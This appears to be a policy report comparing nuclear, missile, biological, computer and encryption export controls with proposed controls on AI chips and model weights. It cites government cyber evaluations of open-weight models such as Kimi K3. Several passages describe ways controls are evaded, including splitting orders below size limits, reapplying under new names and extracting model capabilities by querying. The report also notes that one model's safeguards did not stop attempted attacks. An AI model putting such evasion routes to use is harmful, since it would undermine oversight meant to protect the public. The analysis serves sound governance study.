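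The suppliers reply that the right to peaceful technology depends on keeping it peaceful. They say that few NPT members have been refused listed items, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. They also argue that common rules make trade more predictable, and that their published lists benefit other states. By 2015, 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists, many more than belong to the group.

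The figures only partly support the suppliers. The group does not collect or publish data on approvals and refusals, so outsiders cannot check its claim. EU members refused 813 export licences for dual-use items of all kinds in 2022, worth 0.04% of the Union's exports of goods. But that count leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Maletta and colleagues also cite studies of why civilian nuclear power programmes fail, which mostly point to domestic politics and economics rather than export controls. The controls may have blocked less peaceful technology than critics claim, though buyers can still object that they have no say in the rules.

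That objection has been gaining support. China, a member of the group, has proposed three UN General Assembly resolutions criticising "undue" restrictions on peaceful technology. They passed with 78 votes in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, and 53 states voted against each time. Russia, South Africa and several other members of the group voted for all three.

Some governments and analysts think China's main target in the dispute over nuclear supply is the US-led controls on chips and other advanced technology. If so, the dispute is already partly about AI. The NPT offers buyers a recognised right to peaceful technology in return for inspections. An AI agreement that only listed reasons to refuse exports would offer them nothing comparable, so they would have even less reason to accept it.

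### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with safeguards set by a new International AI Agency. The case for the agreement depends on several claimed similarities between chips and nuclear technology, some much stronger than others.

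Belfield argues that chip supply is even more concentrated than nuclear supply. Each item on the nuclear dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three, mostly in the United States and allied countries. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the dual-use list covers ordinary industrial goods. Complete reactors and enrichment plants presumably have far fewer manufacturers.

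The critics doubt that chip supply will stay so concentrated. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the concentration temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. It also cites reports of large-scale smuggling. Belfield expected an independent Chinese supply chain to take years if not decades, and thought smuggling was relatively small.

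As more countries became able to supply nuclear technology, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from 7 governments to 48, largely by admitting new suppliers. An AI agreement could also admit new suppliers, but the most likely new supplier of advanced chips is China, the main target of the existing export controls.

Sources also disagree about whether AI has any input that suppliers can withhold. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, and Afina and Lewis consider it difficult, if not impossible, to contain because it is software. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that governments can control computing power, but think that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

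The middle position is the most convincing, partly because the nuclear case is less clear-cut than the critics suggest. Enriched uranium is a manufactured product, and Iraq's purchases showed that a determined buyer can build some of the equipment for making it from ordinary industrial goods. Advanced chips resemble that equipment more than they resemble uranium, and supply rules have slowed its spread without stopping it. Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart because they are so easy to copy.

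Chips have one advantage over nuclear material as a means of pressure. Belfield points out that they go out of date quickly, so a buyer that wants to stay at the forefront needs new ones every few years. A supplier can keep enforcing its conditions by withholding the next generation. This works less well against a buyer that only wants a fixed dangerous capability, since better training methods may let it reach that capability with its old chips.

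The comparison is weakest when it comes to separating peaceful uses from harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to weapons grade or reprocessing plutonium, so suppliers can sell reactors and fuel while holding back the most dangerous technology. Suppliers cannot divide a general-purpose AI model this way, because the abilities that help a chemist design a drug may also help someone make a nerve agent. Safeguards separate the two uses only partly, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them cheaply. Inspectors can also confirm that all the chips are where they should be without learning what they are being used for.

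AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons have binary value, since even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes it harder to say what an AI agreement should prevent. A threshold is still possible, because enrichment is gradual too and suppliers settled on 20%. But the suppliers could work backwards from a known weapon, while AI negotiators would have to choose a level of ability without knowing exactly where catastrophe becomes possible.

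Nuclear suppliers also agreed on the danger, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapons could do. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. The cyber tests and incidents of 2026 have made serious harm less hypothetical, but they have not shown a danger on the scale of nuclear war. Governments may therefore be less willing to accept intrusive conditions for AI than they were for reactors.

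The nuclear suppliers could require inspections because an inspectorate already existed. The IAEA dates from 1957, well before the Zangger Committee first met, but Belfield notes that the agency took about thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. He would build an AI agency first and add the chip agreement later. Suppliers who wanted to act sooner could copy the nuclear rules on government assurances, security and retransfer, but they would have to check compliance themselves until states had worked out an AI equivalent of safeguards.

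## Missile and biological controls as precedents

Suppliers of missile and biological technology had no counterpart to the IAEA's inspectors, so they had to find other ways to control exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) sets a numerical threshold and expects its members to refuse almost every sale above it. The Australia Group has no such threshold and relies on long lists and on its members telling each other about the sales they refuse.

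### Where 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres came from

The US government defined the missiles it wanted to control in words before it adopted a numerical threshold. The White House directive *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982) covered any uncrewed vehicle that someone could reasonably modify to carry a nuclear warhead "beyond an immediate tactical area", a phrase that two governments could easily have read differently. The United States then negotiated a common rule with its G7 partners, and in April 1987 they announced a threshold that covered missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

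The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres were both chosen with nuclear missiles in mind. Speier (1997), who had worked on the regime for ten years as a US official, explained in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* that a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kilograms. He said that 300 kilometres was the strategic distance in the most compact regions where a nuclear missile might be used. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) takes this to mean mainly the Middle East. According to a Canadian government release cited in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994), 300 kilometres also seemed a workable figure for export controls. The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations has no comparable link to a particular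 attack.

The threshold also covers civilian rockets, because a space launcher uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners of this. The regime leaves out crewed aircraft, although they can carry nuclear bombs. A Reagan administration official argued that missiles strike faster and with more surprise, and that governments could not feasibly impose similar controls on an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

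### Trading payload for range

A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so its advertised range does not settle which side of the line it is on. Two formulas give a rough idea of the effect, if one ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns:

Final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass without fuel)

Maximum range = (final speed)² / g

Suppose a missile has 1,000 kilograms of structure, 2,000 kilograms of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2.2 kilometres per second. It reaches 1.64 kilometres per second and flies about 275 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead, but reaches 1.86 kilometres per second and flies about 354 kilometres with a 500-kilogram one. The maker could truthfully sell it as a 275-kilometre missile, but it would still cross the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold, which is the ability to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least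 300 kilometres.

The United States and China disagreed about the M-11, a Chinese missile with a range of 280 kilometres. According to Bowen, US officials said that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry over 500 kilograms, while China's leaders denied that it exceeded the limits. The Nautilus Institute similarly recalculated the flight of an American missile-defence interceptor with a 500-kilogram payload, but had to guess some design figures because they were not public.

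AI capability thresholds have a similar problem, since a buyer can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power, better tools or further training. Under a rule like the one for missiles, testers would measure the model in the form closest to the dangerous use, regardless of how the seller advertises it. They would need access that a developer may not want to give to a foreign government.

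### Category I and Category II

Missiles and drones above the line belong to Category I, along with their main parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, whatever their intended use. They may approve a sale only on "rare occasions", after getting binding undertakings from the buyer's government. The supplier's government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use. Members may not export factories for Category I items at all. Speier explains that it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers.

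Category II contains less sensitive items, including rocket fuels, composite materials and complete missiles that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload. Governments review exports of these items case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would add to them, and the assurances the buyer's government gives. The same rules apply to sales between members, and the MTCR states that membership gives no right to receive technology.

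The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre thresholds left a gap, because chemical and biological warheads fit on much smaller missiles. In January 1993 the members kept the thresholds but added a test of intent. If a supplier judges that the buyer intends to use a missile of any size, or any listed part, to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial now also applies.

### Large drones

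The founders put reconnaissance drones in Category I because a drone that carries a camera can usually carry a warhead. By the 2010s many governments wanted large drones for surveillance and for strikes with conventional weapons, and civilian uses were growing. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, set out the American objection in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, arguing that slow drones pose little nuclear threat and that members who refused to sell them were leaving the market to less careful suppliers outside the regime, such as China.

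In March 2018 the United States proposed treating drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II items. Cruise missiles would have stayed in Category I at any speed. Members discussed the idea at nine meetings over more than two years, and US officials revised it repeatedly. But the regime decides by consensus among 35 countries, and some members, which Ford did not name, would not agree.

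In July 2020 the United States adopted the change by itself, without claiming to have moved the threshold. Ford argued that evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence, and that the United States had decided it did so for these slower drones. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the change covered the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* notes that the Biden administration kept the policy.

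Ford had a fair case under the text, since the guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government and US officials still reviewed every sale. But lifting the presumption for a whole class of drones is harder to reconcile with approving Category I sales only on rare occasions.

In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. This effectively extended to drones the exclusion that the founders had made for crewed aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the change modest and argues that sending more capable American missiles and drones to chosen partners would help solve today's security problems.

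### Changing a number when everyone has a veto

The consensus rule preserved the missile threshold but did not stop the largest supplier from working around it. The rule also blocks raising or lowering the limits, which are the same as they were in 1991. When a British MP asked that year about lowering them, the minister replied that the government would have to look carefully at any such proposal (Hansard, 1991).

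The test of intent shows that some change is possible under consensus. But that amendment left the numerical threshold unchanged, and the 22 states that agreed to it were mostly like-minded. Russia did not join until 1995. An AI agreement that included the United States and China from the start would immediately find it harder to agree on changes, and its thresholds would go out of date much faster than those for missiles.

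Negotiators have to decide in advance what happens if members cannot agree on a revision. If the old number stays, a supplier that is losing sales will probably reinterpret it, and others may follow. If the number expires, any member that dislikes the rule can end it by refusing to renew. An automatic schedule of changes avoids both outcomes, if members can agree on one. Recording why members chose the number would also help. Because everyone knows that 500 kilograms represents the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, other governments can at least judge whether Ford was right that slow drones are a different matter.

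### The Australia Group's lists

No single measurement separates a vaccine plant from a biological weapons plant, so the Australia Group controls many kinds of items. Its members require licences for more than 60 chemicals used to make chemical weapons, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. They also control chemical and biological equipment, toxins, and human, animal and plant pathogens. The U.S. government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024) illustrates the biological equipment, which includes filters, centrifugal separators, spray dryers and fermenters (tanks for growing microbes).

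Some biological controls have size limits. The entry for fermenters starts at 20 litres and covers only those that can run without releasing an aerosol. Unlike the missile threshold, this limit serves mainly to exempt ordinary laboratory equipment from licensing. It does not mark the point at which a weapon becomes possible, since a patient buyer could run a smaller tank many times. Entries for pathogens name the organism and set no minimum amount, because a buyer can grow more from a tiny sample. Model weights are similar, since a buyer needs only one copy.

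When an exporter applies to sell a listed item, officials ask whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer is genuine and what record the buyer's country has. Most members refuse very few applications.

### One refusal, two suppliers

Suppose a trading company orders a 500-litre fermenter from a Swiss manufacturer, saying it is for making animal vaccines. Swiss officials find no vaccine plant at the address and refuse the licence. They then send the other members a confidential denial notice so that the company cannot get the fermenter from a supplier in another member country.

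The company turns to a manufacturer in South Korea, whose officials find the notice when they check the application. Under the no-undercut rule, they must consult Switzerland before they approve essentially the same sale. They learn about the missing plant and can ask the company to explain it. South Korea may still approve the sale, for instance if the company shows them a real plant elsewhere. The rule prevents a second supplier from approving the sale without knowing what the first one found, or from quietly taking business that the first gave up for security reasons.

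If the company instead orders several 15-litre fermenters, the list no longer applies. The group's catch-all rule could still apply, but only if the exporter or the authorities know of a weapons purpose. The company could also get around the no-undercut rule by applying under a new name, so that nobody connects it with the notice, or by buying from China, which is not a member. The missile regime's no-undercut rule has the same weaknesses.

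### Did the controls slow anyone down?

The best evidence concerns the Condor II, an Argentine missile designed to fly 800 to 1,000 kilometres. American intelligence found in 1988 that the project's ultimate aim was to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. At first the missile regime did little to stop it, because West European firms kept selling parts although several of their governments belonged to it. After those governments tightened enforcement and more countries joined, Argentina ended the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the embargo and to American diplomatic pressure. Ozga adds that two Brazilian missile systems were cancelled and India's programme was delayed.

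These cases do not show how much the common rules achieved alone, because since 1990 US law has also imposed sanctions on foreign companies that trade in controlled missile technology, and the US government offered some governments access to space projects in return for restraint. Ozga seems about right to conclude that the regime cannot ultimately prevent a country from building missiles but can delay it.

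North Korea shows the limit most clearly. It kept selling Scud missiles to Iran and Syria, and members had little left to threaten it with because it was already isolated. Members can also break the rules. Speier listed public reports that Russia, after joining in 1995, had helped Iran build missiles with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. He could not vouch for the reports but noted that the regime had no procedure for expelling a member.

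There is less evidence about the Australia Group. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes the group's lists as de facto international standards. This shows that the lists have influenced national laws, but not that they have stopped a weapons programme. As with the nuclear suppliers, outsiders cannot check the refusals. Export controls also do not cover domestic purchases. Japan was already a member of the group when the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin there and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

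### Which device suits which AI threshold

| Device | Where it fits best | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong presumption of denial | Weights of models that pass a test of severe harm | Ordinary commercial models start to pass the test |
| Case-by-case review above a line | Compute thresholds for chips and rented capacity | More applications than officials can examine |
| Lists with size limits | Specialised biological models and their training data | Buyers combine or retrain unlisted models |
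| Catch-all control | Models below every threshold | The exporter knows nothing about the user |
| Denial notices and a no-undercut rule | Risk thresholds, which depend on the buyer | A capable supplier stays outside |

A strong presumption of denial lasts only while few buyers have a good reason to want the item. Many buyers now have good reasons to want large drones, and many always had good reasons to want advanced chips. The United States has already moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, much as it did with drones. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore lead to a review. The presumption of denial is better kept for the weights of models that have shown a specific dangerous ability.

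Denial notices would be most useful where the threshold is a judgement of risk, because a second licensing office could learn from them why the first refused. Rival governments might share less than the Australia Group's members do, since refusals are often based on intelligence. Governments could exchange notices about a few hundred transfers of weights or large chip orders a year, but not about the millions of people who use a hosted model.

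## Controls on computers, encryption and intrusion software

The missile threshold has not changed since 1987, but the United States had to keep raising its threshold for computers because companies sold faster ones every year. Encryption and hacking tools were even harder to control because anyone who has a copy can make more. The controls on these three technologies are the closest precedents for controls on AI, which is also commercial, improves quickly and can partly be copied.

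### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), members shared a control list, consulted often and could block one another's exports.

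CoCom's controls on computers seem to have worked well. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study for the US Departments of Commerce and Defense, found few cases in which a hostile country covertly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer during the Cold War. But conditions were unusually favourable, since there were few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control.

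Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has weaker powers. Members report transfers of dual-use goods twice a year, but they cannot overturn each other's licensing decisions, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that no rule stops a member from approving an export that another has refused. The control lists change only by consensus.

Members choose what to list using criteria that they first approved in 1994. In the current text, published by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a dual-use item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members should also consider:

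- whether the item is available from countries outside the arrangement
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether the list can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case it should not normally go on this list too.

Advanced AI chips meet these criteria fairly well because few countries can make them, customs officers can stop them, and regulators can specify them objectively by total processing performance (TPP). Downloadable model weights meet the criteria poorly because no government can recall the copies, and because China is not a member, so a strong open-weight model from a Chinese company counts as availability outside the arrangement. Members could list weights anyway, since the criteria don't specify how well an item must meet them. But the basic requirement concerns military capabilities, which fits a model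 for guiding missiles much better than one that might help a terrorist grow a virus.

### A threshold that kept moving

The United States and Japan, then the only serious makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to control them jointly. At first they listed about ten machines by name and did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that licensing decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold in Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure that depends only on the hardware. The table, compiled from Goodman and colleagues and from McLoughlin and Fergusson, shows how the main threshold changed.

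| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers that needed security safeguards |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | The same |
| 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every 13 months, although the rows do not describe exactly the same rule. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, at least 30 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1991. The increase in 2002 reportedly followed the launch of a single commercial chip, the Itanium. A popular server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 Mtops, which became the new threshold.

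The 1996 rules put countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. For China, Russia and others in the third tier, the threshold was 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers but only 2,000 for military ones, so exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they had. GAO found that this could be difficult without information that only the government held. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. In the same period, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over these exports and paid $8.5 million. Officials could visit a computer after delivery if the host government let them, but a visit confirmed only the machine's location, not its use.

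Congress then made the thresholds harder to change. A 1997 law required exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 Mtops to third-tier countries, and the President could raise that level only after justifying the change in a report and waiting six months. That wait was nearly half the time it took the main threshold to double. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would support ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard was left, but the law required him to keep them.

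### When is a threshold viable?

Goodman and colleagues wanted to choose the number by a method that anyone could repeat and check. They argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military or intelligence problems require high-performance computers, hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers.

The premises lead to a test with two bounds:

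Lower bound = the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control, or the most powerful one that hostile countries already have, whichever is greater

Upper bound = the lowest performance needed for any important dangerous use that lies above the lower bound

A threshold is viable if it lies between the lower and upper bounds. A threshold below the lower bound burdens exporters without denying computers to anyone, while one above the upper bound lets through the computers the government most wants to stop. If every dangerous use requires less performance than the lower bound, no viable threshold exists.

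To find the upper bound, the researchers asked people who ran military applications for the smallest computer that could do the job, and looked up its performance. Time was often the constraint, because breaking a code may be very useful within 24 hours but of little use a month later. For the lower bound, they considered how many units of a machine existed, how small it was, how many companies sold it and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They estimated that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale.

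In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of dangerous uses, mostly in research and weapons design, began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations began at about 10,000. A viable threshold therefore existed, but Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. A threshold meant to restrict the first group of uses would have lasted two years at most. These figures imply that the lower bound would have passed 10,000, where the second group began, around 1998.

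The upper bound can also fall. Better algorithms let people solve the same problem on a smaller computer, much as better training methods make a fixed training-compute threshold for AI less effective. New uses that need more computing power than the old ones can appear, but this isn't guaranteed. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

GAO thought the evidence for the lower bound was poor. It found no empirical support for the claim that machines at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The study's limits were vague. For instance, it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions. The researchers had been asked to assess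 what hostile countries could do with the computers, but they examined only American uses because the US government did not collect the data needed for that assessment.

These criticisms are serious, but they apply to the numbers, not the test. GAO's finding about foreign makers also leaves out American machines diverted through resale, which were much of the researchers' concern. A later Department of Energy study helps show why the second premise matters. A country building its first crude nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers, while China, which had data from real tests, could use faster machines to improve its weapons. The performance at which a computer becomes dangerous therefore depends on who has it.

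The same Stanford researchers repeated the exercise in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker. They found many military uses, but few that were at once extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities and dependent on computers that could still be controlled.

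### Encryption

Governments never found a comparable gap for encryption software. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. The only products companies could easily export had short keys, typically 40 bits, so some companies sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of combinations an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a million keys per second can try them all in 13 days. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need 3 × 10^26 times as long. The key-length threshold was therefore clear and objective, and it marked a real difference in what intelligence agencies could read.

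The key-length threshold failed because stronger products were easy to get. The algorithms were public, foreign programmers could implement them, and in 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Raising the threshold to 56 bits helped only briefly, because in 1998 a privacy group built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes the outcome of the long debate as the liberalisation of strong encryption. From January 2000, American companies could sell products of any key length to most private buyers abroad after a technical review.

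The controls also did lasting damage to ordinary users' security. Many websites and browsers kept support for the weak export keys long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some of them into using those keys. Governments that restrict AI models with strong cyber skills also risk weakening security, because network defenders need those models too.

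### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added entries on intrusion software, after reports that Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined it broadly as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections on a device, and then extracts or changes data or makes the device run instructions from outside. The entries covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

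This was meant to cover spyware companies but not their victims, whose devices contain the software. But it also covered people who look for security flaws to get them fixed. Suppose a researcher in Canada finds a flaw in a browser and writes a short program proving that an attacker could use it to take over a computer. The researcher sends the program and a description of the method to the browser's maker in another country. That description may well count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher could need a licence to send it, while attackers may already be using the flaw.

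The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the entries in 2015. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department dropped the proposal, and the United States sought to renegotiate the entries with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the wording on software. The United States did not publish its own rule until 2021.

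The amendment was sensible because attack and defence use the same methods and differ in the purpose of the exchange. An AI agreement could likewise exempt defined kinds of defensive work. However, correcting the entries took four years, even though the regime's members mostly agreed about the problem.

### What open-weight models can do

The viability test can be applied to AI if it measures capability instead of computer performance. The lower bound is then the capability of the best model outside the agreement's control, usually the best open-weight model. The upper bound is the lowest capability above that level that would enable a serious attack.

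The best public evidence on the lower bound for cyberattack concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported their tests a week later in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

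One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The first milestones are reaching the faulty code and crashing it, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test is The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

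| Measure | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest closed models. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The estimate for full exploits is more precise. Kimi K3 produced none for the 41 flaws, so if those are typical, its true success rate on such flaws is probably below 9%.

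UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure full ability, so public users would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. As in the earlier tests, the simulated network had no defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably conclude that the gap is real but narrowing.

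The trend supports them. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In June 2026, AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where it matched a model from the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. AISI also made little effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

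AISI made that estimate before it tested Kimi K3. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, although AISI cautions against projecting the lag forward in this way. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the simulated network, still short of the 22 that Mythos Preview averaged in April.

### How long would an AI threshold last?

If open models keep trailing closed ones by as much as they have recently, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones in four to seven months. Requiring a licence for models at that level would then restrict very little. A 90-day licensing process would take up 43% to 75% of those four to seven months.

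Setting the threshold higher would not make the controls effective for longer. If governments chose a level that closed models will reach in a year, open models would reach it in 16 to 19 months. No model would need a licence for the first 12 of those months, so the threshold would still restrict access to that level of capability for only four to seven months. However, governments would have a year to set up the licensing office and agree on the test.

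Whether a gap exists at all depends on the danger:

- **Attacks on small, weakly defended networks.** The gap has nearly closed, since Kimi K3 can already do this some of the time. A threshold could still withhold models that do it reliably.
- **Full exploits for well-tested software such as browsers.** There was a clear gap in July 2026, when the leading closed models succeeded on about half the tasks and Kimi K3 on none.
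- **Attacks on fully hardened networks.** The outside evaluation of GPT-6 Astra found that it did not succeed against them. A threshold here would be ahead of both open and closed models, which makes it the best place to agree on one early.
- **Military surveillance and targeting.** Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercially available models can already contribute to these uses, and that debate about weapons of mass destruction has drawn attention away from them. If so, a threshold on general models has no gap left to protect.
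- **Biological weapons.** Nobody can apply the test with confidence. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and the trial of novices in a laboratory could not establish whether the models of mid-2025 gave substantial help. Both bounds are therefore uncertain.

Khlaaf and colleagues would go further and abandon restrictions on weights, because attackers can extract parameters and training data from a model by querying it. Such copying weakens these controls, but the results for Kimi K3 suggest that it has not yet given outsiders all the capabilities of the best closed models. A lead of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when people with access to the strongest models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools.

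Chips pass the test more easily than models do because they can't be downloaded. The weak point for chips is the upper bound, which falls as training becomes more efficient. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest lowering a compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of benchmarks with less computing power than before. This would tie revisions to a measurement, though the governments involved would first have to agree on the benchmarks.

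The lower bound rises for different reasons with computers and AI models. Computers became uncontrollable because many companies sold millions of them, and no single decision could have stopped that. The lower bound for AI models rises mainly when one of a few developers publishes its weights. The lag could grow if those developers' governments joined an agreement and required a license to publish weights for the first time, which the usual public-domain exemption would not allow. Theft, copying models through prompts and cheaper training would still shorten the lag.

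The same fact makes it risky to retire a threshold automatically when an open-weight model passes the test. Such a rule would keep governments from controlling what everyone already has, but it would also let a single developer end the control for everybody by publishing a model. A company losing sales to the licence requirement would have a reason to do so.

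## Drafting a set of principles

Negotiators could borrow from older export-control regimes most of the text they need for AI exports. They could also draw on several published designs for AI agreements, which differ mainly in whether officials judge a country, a model or a single transfer.

### Published designs

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, officials would judge whether countries comply with agreed safeguards, and only those that do could buy large quantities of advanced chips. Belfield proposes four steps. First, suppliers would register every advanced chip. Second, there would be random audits, with the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chips. Third, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. Finally, members would refuse to supply states outside the agreement. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that these advanced chips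 make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the chip trade would be unaffected.

Belfield accepts that his agreement would encourage smuggling, divide states into those that may have the chips and those that may not, and possibly antagonise China. He replied in 2024 that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That reply is weaker now that the United States reviews some chip sales to China case by case.

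*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also proposes certifying countries, but adds a ban on importing goods made with AI from uncertified countries. States could also refuse to send those countries chips. A country that failed to enforce these bans could lose its own certificate, which discourages governments from leaving costly sanctions to others. National regulators would deal with the companies, easing the worry that foreign inspectors might take the companies' secrets.

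Certifying countries suits chip exports because officials approving an order cannot test a model that the buyer has not trained yet. It suits exports of model weights less well because a country with excellent regulators can still have a careless buyer.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which government safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold while developers were still training them. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to halt the work. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to join. It is the only one of these three designs that would directly stop a dangerous model that nobody exports, but it would also require governments to give up the most.

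Two essays by Martin and Kelly from November 2026 also concern development more than trade. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that governments can constrain AI development and deployment in ways that others can verify and audit. If Martin and Kelly are right, the two governments could eventually agree on much more than exports.

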